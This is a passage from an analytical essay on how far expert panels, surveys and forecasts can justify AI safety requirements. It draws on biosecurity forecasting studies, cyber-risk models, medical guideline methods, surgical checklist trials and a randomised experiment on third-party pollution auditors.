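The safeguards in the last row include protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would also have to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the package removes about nine-tenths of what AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points), though medians don't subtract exactly. A survey in which 51% to 84% of experts agree that filtering helps can't provide such an estimate.

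The 0.4% estimate is for the whole package, so it can't justify model safeguards or DNA screening on its own. Conditional forecasts may also reflect more than the effect of the control. Governments that have made screening compulsory probably take biological risk seriously in other ways too, such as through better laboratory safety and surveillance, and an expert may lower the estimate partly for those reasons. A question about a control's effect should therefore tell experts to hold everything else fixed, though some will still find that hard.

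The same experts badly underestimated the pace of AI. Most thought that no model would match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. This error undermines their 0.3% estimate, which they gave when they expected the capability to be years away. By their own reasoning, the risk without new safeguards should have been several times higher. The error doesn't refute their 1.5% estimate, which was conditional on a model reaching that level.

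### Scoring the forecasters against a trial

A later trial showed experts making the opposite mistake. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

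Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast for the group with language models was 27%. Superforecasters came closest, with 16%, while the median virologist, who presumably knew most about the work, said 40%. The trial's percentages represent only four or five people in each group, so the true rates are uncertain, but not uncertain enough to make 27% plausible.

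Experts had thus underestimated AI's progress on a written test and overestimated how much it would help with lab work. Because these errors went in opposite directions, a reader cannot correct for them by shifting every forecast the same way. Knowing virology was evidently not enough to predict how novices would do with a chatbot, which few people had observed before the trial.

Parry and colleagues then did something close to performance weighting. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers and looked separately at the top fifth, made up of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. This group's median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full sample. The definition here also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the cutoff of a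 fifth arbitrarily. Knowing about pipettes and cell cultures also doesn't make someone good at forecasting epidemics, which depend on whether anyone wants to cause one and how governments respond.

The medians do not show how widely forecasters disagreed. In the full sample, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the range narrowed considerably. Some of this change came from learning from the trial, but some may have come from forecasters moving towards the group, which would narrow the range whether or not the group was right.

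### Elicitation inside risk models

Researchers have also begun to build experts' estimates into quantitative models of AI risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists expert elicitation as a way to estimate probabilities where data are missing, but warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure.

The most detailed attempt so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers cyberattacks. Each of its nine models multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, with a 10% success rate and $100,000 in damage per success, and so cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raises the success rate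 to 15%, the damage rises to $15 million. A control that lowers the rate to 12% then prevents $3 million of damage a year, which a company or regulator can compare with the cost of the control.

For a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol to estimate how each factor would change as AI solved harder tasks on two benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and reasons. Some answers were obviously careless. One expert ignored the starting value and gave a number three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers still weighted all nine experts equally. A scoring scheme like Cooke's might have given the careless answers less influence, if the researchers could have found suitable calibration questions.

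Because this work takes experts weeks, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists and supply the AI-related estimates for the other risk models. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for how much AI adds to the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which focuses on how to evaluate simulated panels, mentions an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Simulated experts are quick enough to use for finding which estimates matter most in a risk model, but a requirement shouldn't rest on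 their answers yet.

The cyber models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or modified a model that anyone can download. The results therefore describe the risk without working safeguards. To estimate how much a filter would help, researchers would have to ask experts how often it stops attackers and what those attackers do next. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that specialists can see where they disagree, which is useful even if every number is wrong.

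### When there are no outcomes to check

A companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describes a small test of expert review. The researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was checking, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test had one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, for which he had years of cases to draw on.

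Nobody has such cases for catastrophes. Suppose the median expert was right that the annual risk of a major epidemic is 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would then be about 88% without safeguards and 96% with them. Because a decade without a major epidemic is likely either way, it would be very weak evidence about whether the safeguards had worked. Performance weighting doesn't solve this, since it needs known answers to score experts against. Comparing two independent sets of estimates doesn't solve it either because, as Murray and colleagues point out, both may be wrong.

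They propose to register some predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers, and to check others against data on real attacks. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve every task on one of the benchmarks, attacks per gang will rise substantially, enough for security firms to notice. If that doesn't happen, the estimates need revising. Even if it does, the cause will be hard to establish, because AI systems keep improving while attackers change their methods.

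Expert predictions are easier to check when they concern the early steps between a requirement and its effect. Before New York City began enforcing its law on hiring tools, researchers could have asked experts what share of employers would post a bias audit. The student investigators later found audits from less than 5%. An expert who had predicted 60% would have had to explain the gap, and legislators would have had reason to be careful about relying on that expert's advice on compulsory audits.

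## When is agreement among experts and stakeholders weak evidence?

An expert who predicts that few employers will obey an audit law may have watched a similar law fail elsewhere, or may be guessing. Panels and surveys usually record the prediction but not the reason for it. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman argue in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (*BMJ*, 2019) that people who write clinical guidelines should collect the reasons separately. They call what an expert has observed "expert evidence" and what the expert concludes from it "expert opinion".

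### What the surgeon saw

Their example is a surgeon who has operated on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it. This record is evidence, but if the surgeon says that the operation is effective, that is an opinion, which may be wrong even if the record is accurate.

Whether the record supports the opinion depends on how many of the men would have died without surgery. Suppose 1% would have died of the cancer while the surgeon was following them. Even if the operation did nothing, there would be a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no deaths. If 5% would have died, the chance would be only 0.6%, and the record would support the opinion much more strongly. Colleagues who know about the 100 patients can look up death rates and make this calculation, but those who hear only that the operation works can only decide whether to trust the surgeon.

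The same distinction applies to AI. A rating of "absolutely essential" for human review gives others little to question. They would have more to question if a radiologist reported overruling an AI tool 30 times in a year, and that later biopsies settled 25 of those cases and proved the radiologist right in 22. They could then ask what happened in the cases where the radiologist accepted the tool's answer.

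Schünemann and colleagues propose to treat experts' observations much like research data:

1. The organisers pick out questions that matter for the recommendation and that published research can't easily answer.
2. They send the experts a structured form that asks what they have seen, such as how many patients they treated and what happened to them.
3. They combine the answers and judge how trustworthy they are, by the standards they would apply to a published series of cases.
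4. They give the panel a summary before it meets and make the details public.
5. The panel members draw their own conclusions.

For a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare and dangerous clotting disorder, experts reported how many patients they had seen and estimated how well various treatments worked. These estimates were already partly opinion, since nobody observes a treatment's effect directly. The guideline developers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, but used it because individual doctors were otherwise relying on even fewer cases and on their own memories.

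A panel on traditional Chinese medicine for skin conditions drew on theory, research and members' experience, then voted on prewritten recommendations. Readers of the published guideline can't tell which evidence led to which recommendation. Most AI frameworks that rely on panels have the same problem.

Recording experts' memories on a form doesn't make those memories reliable. Experts forget some cases and remember others too well, and like everyone else, they can be misled by small numbers. Schünemann and colleagues expect their method to usually reduce the weight panels give to experts, but they had tried it in only a few guidelines and called for others to test it.

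### What weakens an endorsement

Agreement is most useful when experts have seen a control succeed or fail, reached their views separately and would have rejected a bad proposal. Panels on AI safety often meet none of these conditions, and sometimes they don't ask what effect a control has. The members of FUTURE-AI, for example, rated importance, but a control can address an important problem without reducing it.

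Even when a question is about effects, experts may have no way to answer it from experience. National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that randomly assigned about 2,500 patients to wear the stockings or go without. Clots formed in 10% of the patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without. A doctor who had put stockings on hundreds of patients would have seen nine out of ten avoid a clot and could have taken this as success, because nothing on the ward would have shown that patients without stockings did about as well.

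Specialists who recommend safeguards against rare catastrophes have even less to go on than that doctor, who at least saw some clots.

Large panels look reassuring because individual mistakes should cancel out, but they cancel only if people make different mistakes. Suppose that each member of a panel estimates how much a control reduces harm. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the average of n estimates has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The panel is then only as reliable as this number of independent experts:

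n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 117 experts, the size of FUTURE-AI's final vote, and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 117/35.8, or about 3.3.

| Panel members | Independent opinions if r = 0.1 | Independent opinions if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 27 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| 117 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption and could be lower or higher, but people who read the same reviews, attend the same conferences and comment on the same draft tend to make the same errors. The effective number of independent experts can't exceed 1/r, however many such people join. Adding a thousand more experts of the same kind to the 117 would raise it by less than 0.1, whereas adding one expert whose errors were independent would raise it by 1 if the organisers weighted that person's answer properly. An organiser with money for one more member should therefore look for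 someone who learned about the problem differently, such as a hospital's complaints officer.

Panel members may also have something to gain from what they recommend. Schünemann and colleagues count research funding, consulting income and shares as financial interests, and a person's own publications and institutional loyalties as intellectual ones. These interests are associated with bias, but they don't always bias a judgement. An AI auditor, for example, knows a lot about audits but benefits when a framework makes them compulsory. Excluding everyone with such interests would leave panels short of knowledge. It makes more sense to ask the auditor how many serious faults past audits found, which others can check, and to leave the vote on compulsory audits to people who don't sell them.

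When people choose for themselves whether to join a panel, the panel can be unanimous on a question that divides the profession, even if no member has anything to gain. This self-selection probably also affected FUTURE-AI's consortium.

Agreement is also weak evidence when a panel approves almost everything. Suppose there are 200 proposed controls, of which 100 work and 100 are useless, and a panel endorses 98 of the working controls and 90 of the useless ones. Of the 188 controls it endorsed, 98 work, or about 52%. Half of the original list works, so the panel's endorsement raises the chance that a control works by about two percentage points.

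Rejection by this panel is more informative than its endorsement. Of the 12 controls it rejects, only two work, so a rejected control has a 17% chance of working. But the panel still endorses 90 of the 100 useless controls. A stricter panel that endorsed 80 of the working controls and 30 of the useless ones would raise the chance that an endorsed control works to 73%, though it would reject 20 working ones.

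These approval rates are invented, and nobody knows how often real AI panels endorse useless measures, which is the rate that matters most. Organisers could estimate it by adding deliberately weak items, such as controls that trials have already found ineffective, and wording them so that they don't stand out. The survey by Uuk and colleagues had no such items. If a panel endorsed four out of five weak items, its endorsement of the others would be only weak evidence that they work.

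### One panel, split in two

A recent experiment gives some idea of how much a panel's agreement depends on who is on it. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (2026), Nello, Tedone and colleagues recruited 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives to rate 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. They randomly divided the panel into two groups of 25 with a similar mix of professions. A statement passed if at least 75% of a group agreed with it.

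In the first round, one group passed 20 statements and the other passed 13. At least seven statements would therefore have been included in a guideline or left out depending on which half of the panel voted.

Nello and colleagues designed their study to compare human and AI-assisted rewriting of statements that failed. They report that both groups rated the same statements on the same scale in the first round, and that the rewriting began only after that round closed. Panel members knew that AI would help revise the statements for one group, but they didn't know which group they were in.

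Chance can strongly affect whether a statement reaches 75% agreement in a group of 25, which takes 19 votes. If exactly 75% of all suitable experts agreed with a statement, a random group of 25 would pass it only about 56% of the time. Strict raters also affect many statements at once, because each person rates the whole list. The average rating was 4.24 out of 5 in one group and 3.90 in the other. Nello and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a more critical second group, but they ran no statistical test on the difference. This is also a single study, so a repeat might produce a smaller or larger gap.

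After one round of rewriting, the two groups passed 26 and 24 statements. Readers who saw only those totals would think the groups had agreed nearly all along. In the AI-assisted group, support for a statement on safety monitoring rose from seven of the 16 people who answered to 12 of 16, exactly the threshold. The new version cited more evidence from existing documents, which may have persuaded people for good reasons, but nobody had run a new study of safety monitoring between the two votes.

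Organisers can reduce this dependence on a single panel by using two. *Developing good practice indicators to assist mental health practitioners*, a Delphi study on talking with young people about their online lives, considered a statement for its final list only if two separate panels each reached consensus on it. If only one panel did, the researchers recorded a "near-miss" when most of the other panel leaned the same way and a "conflict" when most leaned the other way. A second panel guards against some bad luck in recruitment, but not against a mistake that both panels have learned.

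### Medicine's record with expert opinion

Medical guideline developers have spent decades trying to match the strength of their advice to the evidence. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), in which panels rate their certainty about a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4* that evidence from randomised trials starts as high. Panels then lower the rating for problems such as bias, small numbers, conflicting results or studies of a somewhat different question.

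The panel then makes a strong or conditional recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) states that strong recommendations generally require high or moderate certainty, and that low certainty should lead to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances. Experts still interpret the evidence and vote, but a unanimous vote doesn't raise the certainty rating.

Some older schemes rank expert opinion as the lowest level of evidence. Schünemann and colleagues object that an opinion is an interpretation of evidence and so doesn't belong in the ranking. Labeling a recommendation "expert opinion" can also obscure what it is based on. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* (Ponce, Alvarez-Villalobos and colleagues, 2017) examined 69 guidelines with 2,390 recommendations, of which 907 carried the label. For 91% of those 907, the guideline gave no reason for using it.

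Many of these recommendations were based on research into a different question. Panels had extrapolated from randomised trials in 40% of cases and from observational studies in 38%. None of the 907 recommendations explicitly rested on the panel's clinical experience alone. Readers who dismissed everything labelled as expert opinion would therefore sometimes discard useful indirect evidence, but they can't tell from the label how far a panel extrapolated. A sentence describing the evidence would be more useful to them than the label alone.

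Relying on consensus may also make panels more willing to issue strong recommendations on weak evidence. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined recommendations for which the evidence was low quality, in guidelines from American heart and cancer societies that label each recommendation as based on consensus or on evidence. In the heart guidelines, 58% of these recommendations were strong when panels used consensus, compared with 38% when they used the evidence-based approach. In the cancer guidelines the figures were 32% and 27%, and the difference was clearer after adjusting for the grouping of recommendations within guidelines.

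Of the 115 strong consensus recommendations in the heart guidelines, 113 were in favour of doing something and two were against. These counts don't isolate the effect of using consensus, because the societies turn to it when evidence is lacking, and the topics may differ in other ways. But they fit a familiar pattern, in which people who meet to write safety advice tend to add measures rather than tell everyone to stop taking them. AI frameworks also consist mostly of measures to take.

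GRADE allows strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence in a few situations, such as when a treatment may help with a life-threatening illness. Yao and colleagues found 354 strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence across the two societies and judged that only 66 fell under one of these exceptions.

Trials have contradicted a good deal of accepted medical practice. Herrera-Perez and colleagues reviewed 3,017 randomised trials in three leading medical journals and found 396 medical reversals, cases where a trial found an established practice no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. They counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or doctors demonstrably used it outside trials.

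One reversal concerned a safety routine that resembles many AI controls. American health authorities had recommended gloves and gowns to stop antibiotic-resistant bacteria from spreading. Researchers randomly assigned 20 intensive care units either to continue their usual practice or to require staff to wear gloves and gowns for all contact with every patient. The units with the stricter rule had 1.71 fewer new acquisitions of two resistant bacteria per 1,000 patient-days, but the plausible range ran from about six fewer to almost three more. The rule might have some benefit that the trial was too small to detect, but most people would have expected a clearer result because it is easy to understand how a glove blocks bacteria.

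The total of 396 amounts to 13% of all the trials. But 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which couldn't be reversals by definition. Among the remaining 1,644, the share is 24%. It would be a mistake to conclude that a quarter of established medicine doesn't work, for several reasons:

- Researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and leading journals may prefer surprising results.
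- Systematic reviews, which combine all the available trials, confirmed 209 of the reversals. Reviews were inconclusive for 109, and for 78 there was no review.
- A trial that finds no clear benefit hasn't always ruled one out. In the trial of mammography from age 40, deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower with screening, and the plausible range ran from 34% lower to 4% higher.
- The figure is closer to a count of trials than of separate practices. Two of the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail concern the same heart operation.

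The reversal rate also varies between fields. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices (13%) in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. Systematic reviews had confirmed only 20 of the 64, mostly because nobody had reviewed the others.

Some of these practices came not from consensus panels but from earlier trials or observational studies, which are better support than most AI controls have. The reversals therefore can't give a failure rate for AI requirements, but they make it hard to argue that a control must work because experienced professionals have recommended it for years.

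### Parachutes

Defenders of an untested control can reply that some things obviously work. The best-known version of this argument is a mock review by Smith and Pell, published in the *BMJ* in 2003. They searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none, but nobody concludes from this that people should jump without one.

Parachutes, however, have a great deal of evidence behind them. People know what happens to someone who falls from an aircraft with and without one, and the difference is enormous and immediate. Hardly anything else could explain why the people with parachutes survive. A randomised trial is useful when it is uncertain what would happen without the intervention, which is not the case here.

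A few medical treatments have effects almost as obvious as a parachute's. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug for a particular type of rectal cancer. In all of the first 12 patients who took it, doctors could no longer find any sign of the tumour. Such tumours almost never disappear on their own, so even this small trial without a comparison group is persuasive evidence of the drug's immediate effect. Doctors learned this by observing patients, and no panel could have established it by voting beforehand. Doctors have also compared more ordinary treatments to parachutes, and trials of some of these later found no benefit.

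Few AI controls have effects as visible as a parachute's. When a rule requires clinicians to review AI recommendations, most patients would have been fine without the review, some errors get through despite it, and clinicians might have caught others without the rule. The rule's effect is therefore hard to see, much like the effect of compression stockings after a stroke.

GRADE has a formal category for advice that needs no rating of the evidence, the good practice statement. Guyatt, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2016) give their view of it in the title of their guidance, *Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements*. A statement has to meet five criteria:

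- It is clear and tells people what to do.
- It is necessary, because people might otherwise do the wrong thing.
- Following it would bring a large net benefit, once the panel has considered all the consequences.
- Collecting and summarising the evidence would be a poor use of the panel's time.
- The panel can write out the reasoning that links indirect evidence to the statement.

An earlier test was to spell out the alternative to a requirement and see whether it sounded laughable. A requirement that hospitals keep a list of the AI tools they use would probably pass this test. Without a list, a hospital that hears about a dangerous fault can't find the tool and switch it off, and few people would defend not knowing which tools are running on the wards. A requirement that a clinician review every AI recommendation doesn't pass, because a hospital could sensibly have clinicians review only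 high-risk advice or a random sample. It would be well worth a panel's time to find out how many errors reviewers catch.

Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, criticizes the category itself, pointing out that "large net benefit" and "poor use of time" are subjective, particularly when nobody has reviewed the evidence. Some panels review the evidence, find too little for the strong recommendation they wanted, and issue a good practice statement instead, which Norris argues they should never do. Other panels make strong recommendations where the existing guidance calls for good practice statements. This was true of 18% of World Health Organization (WHO) recommendations that were strong despite weak evidence.

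Norris would replace the category with several types of statement, sorted by what supports them. Recommendations about uncertain effects would need a systematic review. Others could rest on "scientific fundamentals", such as the physics that makes parachutes work or the size of particles a mask filter stops. A third group would rest on human rights, ethics or professional norms. *GRADE guidance update on developing good practice statements*, published later, makes a similar distinction between statements based on ethics and human rights, on essential principles and practices, and on established scientific evidence.

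Some AI controls do rest on something like scientific fundamentals. An AI tool without permission to change prescriptions can't change one as long as the permissions work as designed, which engineers can check directly. But this only rules out changes made by the tool itself. A clinician may still copy a wrong dose from the tool's advice into the prescription. Norris similarly warns that a mask filter that stops a virus in the laboratory may do much less for a community where people wear masks badly or not at all.

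### What endorsement can support

Anyone writing a framework needs to know whether a control works, whether people can carry it out, what it costs, whether the people affected will accept it, and what those people care about most. GRADE treats cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity as secondary considerations when turning evidence into a recommendation, and experts often know more about these than researchers do.

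A WHO panel on cervical cancer had evidence suggesting that nurses got better results than doctors with cryotherapy, which freezes abnormal tissue. During the meeting, the panel learned that junior doctors in some countries earn less than nurses and midwives. A strong recommendation for nurses, which had seemed natural, could therefore have reduced access to treatment where money was short. The organisers asked members to describe what they knew about salaries so that everyone could use the same information and the report could include it. This was expert evidence about feasibility, which no trial of cryotherapy would have contained.

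A night-shift manager might tell a panel setting AI safety requirements that one radiologist covers three hospitals after midnight, which could make a requirement for a second reader unworkable. That report would be more useful to the panel than a hundred votes from people who didn't know about the staffing.

For questions about values, people's answers can be the main evidence. If most patients say they would rather wait a week for a doctor's diagnosis than get one from an AI system today, their answers still show what they prefer, even though they may have misjudged the risks. Schünemann and colleagues include patients among the experts for this reason. Other people's guesses about patients' preferences are a poor substitute, because a panel of clinicians can agree unanimously that patients don't mind AI in their care when a survey of patients would show otherwise.

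Endorsement also bears on legitimacy, meaning whether the people bound by a rule have reason to accept it as fairly made. Hospitals may follow a requirement more willingly if they helped write it, and patients have a claim to be heard about risks they will bear. Legitimacy depends on who took part, so a vote dominated by developers can't make a rule legitimate for patients. A rule is easier to accept in a vote than to follow on a busy ward, and only observation can show whether people follow it.

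Some clinical guidelines already state what kind of support their guidance has. *From evidence to action*, a set of Italian recommendations on spatial neglect after a stroke, answers two of its clinical questions with formal GRADE recommendations. For two others, the panel found no studies comparing the treatments, so it gave practical advice and warned that this advice rests on members' experience and agreement. *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021*, on acute respiratory distress syndrome, has a further category called "In our practice" statements. These describe what doctors currently do where the evidence can't support a recommendation, and are not intended as advice. An AI framework could likewise report that most hospitals on its panel have a clinician check every recommendation, without requiring other hospitals to do the same.

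## How far does evidence from other industries carry over to AI?

Experts who have never seen a control work on AI may have seen it work somewhere else. Anthropic, for example, loosely based the safety levels in its policy on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The argument for borrowing a control has three steps:

1. The control reduced harm in another industry.
2. AI resembles that industry in the respects that made the control work.
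3. The control should therefore reduce harm from AI.

An analogy with another industry assumes that a control worked there and that it would also work for AI. Critics usually dispute the second assumption by listing ways in which AI is different. The first may also be wrong, since an industry can use a control for decades without anyone measuring its effect. Judging the second requires some idea of why the control worked, because otherwise nobody can tell which differences matter.

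### The surgical checklist

Surgery took the checklist largely from aviation, where engineers can usually work out one best sequence of steps for each flight condition and test it in the air. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They include the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and a sponge count.

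*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients operated on before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 operated on afterwards. The hospitals ranged from a large centre in Seattle to a rural one in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a complication fell from 11% to 7%.

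It is less clear why complications fell. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the cut, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. That probably explains some of the benefit. But at one hospital, staff already carried out all six steps for 94% of patients, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though that rate didn't change. The checklist may have got the team talking to each other. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect), or the hospital may have been improving anyway. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room didn't account for the fall, and they argue that results rarely change so much within a year. But they had no comparison group of hospitals working without the checklist, so they couldn't establish what caused the fall.

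Governments still acted quickly. Britain's National Health Service launched a national programme within weeks, and from July 2010 Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. By 2013 almost all of the province's large community hospitals reported using one 99% or 100% of the time.

This gave researchers a natural experiment. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 216,000 procedures from the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

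Supporters of the checklist mostly blamed the way Ontario had introduced it. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by Lucian Leape, who thought that surgical teams had probably not used the checklist, even though hospitals reported that they had, because "gaming is universal". Nine out of ten hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had used a standard version unchanged, which Leape took as a sign that they had not worked with staff to adapt it.

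Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, makes a similar case in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He writes that British hospitals also reported almost universal adoption, but that observers found staff following the critical elements in just 9% of cases. He contrasts this with the American Veterans Administration, which gave surgical teams a day of training. Deaths there fell by 18% across 74 hospitals compared with controls, though the decline took three months to begin.

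Gawande also objects that the Ontario study was too small to detect a modest benefit, and here he is clearly right. Its results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the observed drop was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be a worthwhile benefit. But they don't fit a halving of deaths, the finding that made the checklist famous.

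Urbach and colleagues complain that few of their critics considered that the checklist might do little. They argue that its separate steps could not together have halved deaths, and that North American hospitals had already followed many of those steps for decades. Teams also tend to skip the checklist for emergency patients, who are more likely to die, so any study that counts only patients with a completed checklist will make it look more effective than it is.

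For someone writing an AI framework, Ontario is in one way a closer precedent than the eight hospitals. Haynes and colleagues tested a checklist at sites with a committed local leader and management support. The Ontario evidence comes from a requirement to use a checklist, with recorded compliance. If Leape and Gawande are right, the requirement failed even though the checklist itself works.

A randomised trial in Norway is better evidence on the checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) describes how five surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order, so that those still waiting for it served as the comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. A follow-up, *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist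 Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019), linked use of all three parts of the checklist to better care. The share of patients who got antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and surgical infections fell by half. A rise of about nine percentage points seems too small to halve infections, so something else probably helped.

Results for the surgical checklist are mixed across the wider literature. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies, only four of which had a comparison group observed over the same period. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them. Three-quarters of the studies in developing countries found a significant fall in deaths, but none of those in developed countries did. A later Scottish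 study, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, did find one, reporting a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths and no similar trend among patients who had no surgery. But Scotland had introduced the checklist as part of a larger safety programme, so not all of the fall can be attributed to it.

A checklist plausibly works by getting people to do things they already know they should do, so it helps most where they often forget. It could work the same way for a hospital's checks before it switches on an AI tool. But the items on the list still have to prevent harm. Hardly any item on an AI checklist has evidence like that for properly timed antibiotics in surgery, which cut infections at the site of the operation by 33% to 88% in earlier studies.

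### Who pays the auditor

AI experts rate third-party audits highly, and other industries have long used them. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements at most plants, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them.

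Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire this kind of auditor. For a randomly chosen half of them, the rules changed in four ways:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
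- The auditor's fee came from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the incentives made the difference rather than the choice of auditor. Plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants reduced it most, probably because the regulator kept its heaviest penalties for them.

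Few studies of any safety rule are this good. The researchers ran a randomised trial in ordinary conditions and followed the effect from the auditor's report to the pollution itself. But plants in both groups had audits, so the trial shows what happens when the client no longer picks and pays the auditor. It doesn't estimate how much audits achieve compared with having none. The old system is a reason for caution about compulsory audits in general, since the regulator trusted the reports so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

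The conflict of interest would be the same in AI. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. A rule on AI auditors could copy the Gujarat reforms. Copying all four would be safest, because the experiment tested them together and can't show which ones mattered.

Repeating the measurements would be the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. A second engineer can sample the same chimney two weeks later, and a second auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates from the same records. But two honest auditors who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon may reach different answers because they tried different prompts. Assigning auditors at random also requires a pool of competent auditors. And the auditors' reports mattered in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.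 Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Bias audits of hiring tools look like the best place in AI to repeat the experiment, because they involve many employers and produce a number that others can check.

### A customary control, tested late

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In a 2023 IBM study, phishing was the largest single source of successful breaches. Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The US health department recommends monthly simulations for all medium and large healthcare organisations, and a multi-billion-dollar industry supplies the training.

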